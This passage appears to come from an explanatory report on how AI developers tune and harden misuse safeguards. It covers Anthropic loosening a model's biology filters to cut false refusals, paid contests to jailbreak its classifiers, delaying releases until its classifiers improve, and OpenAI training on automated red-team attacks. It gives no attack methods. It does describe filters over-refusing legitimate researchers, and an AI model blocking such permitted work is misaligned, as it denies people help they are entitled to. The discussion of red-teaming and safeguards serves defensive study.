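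Filters also need to be loosened when they block legitimate requests. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The size of the cut suggests that the original filter had blocked many legitimate researchers. A developer that adds a filter after every new attack will accumulate such errors unless it also corrects them.

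Anthropic also tries to find attacks before outsiders use them, partly by running paid contests to break its Constitutional Classifiers. Peng and colleagues recommend such bounties because they encourage people to report a jailbreak instead of exploiting it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

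OpenAI relies more on training its main models on GPT-Red's attacks, so each release can learn from weaknesses found in earlier ones. Retraining a main model takes much longer than updating a filter, but the protection doesn't depend on a separate program recognizing the attack.

The November essay also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which Nolan attributes to work on security and alignment.

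The pause fits the argument about low-stakes failures. Anthropic had shown in July that it could patch a filter within weeks, yet in November it chose to hold models back rather than release them and patch them later. The first successful use of a new attack can do more damage as models become more capable, and even a fast patch comes too late to prevent that first use.
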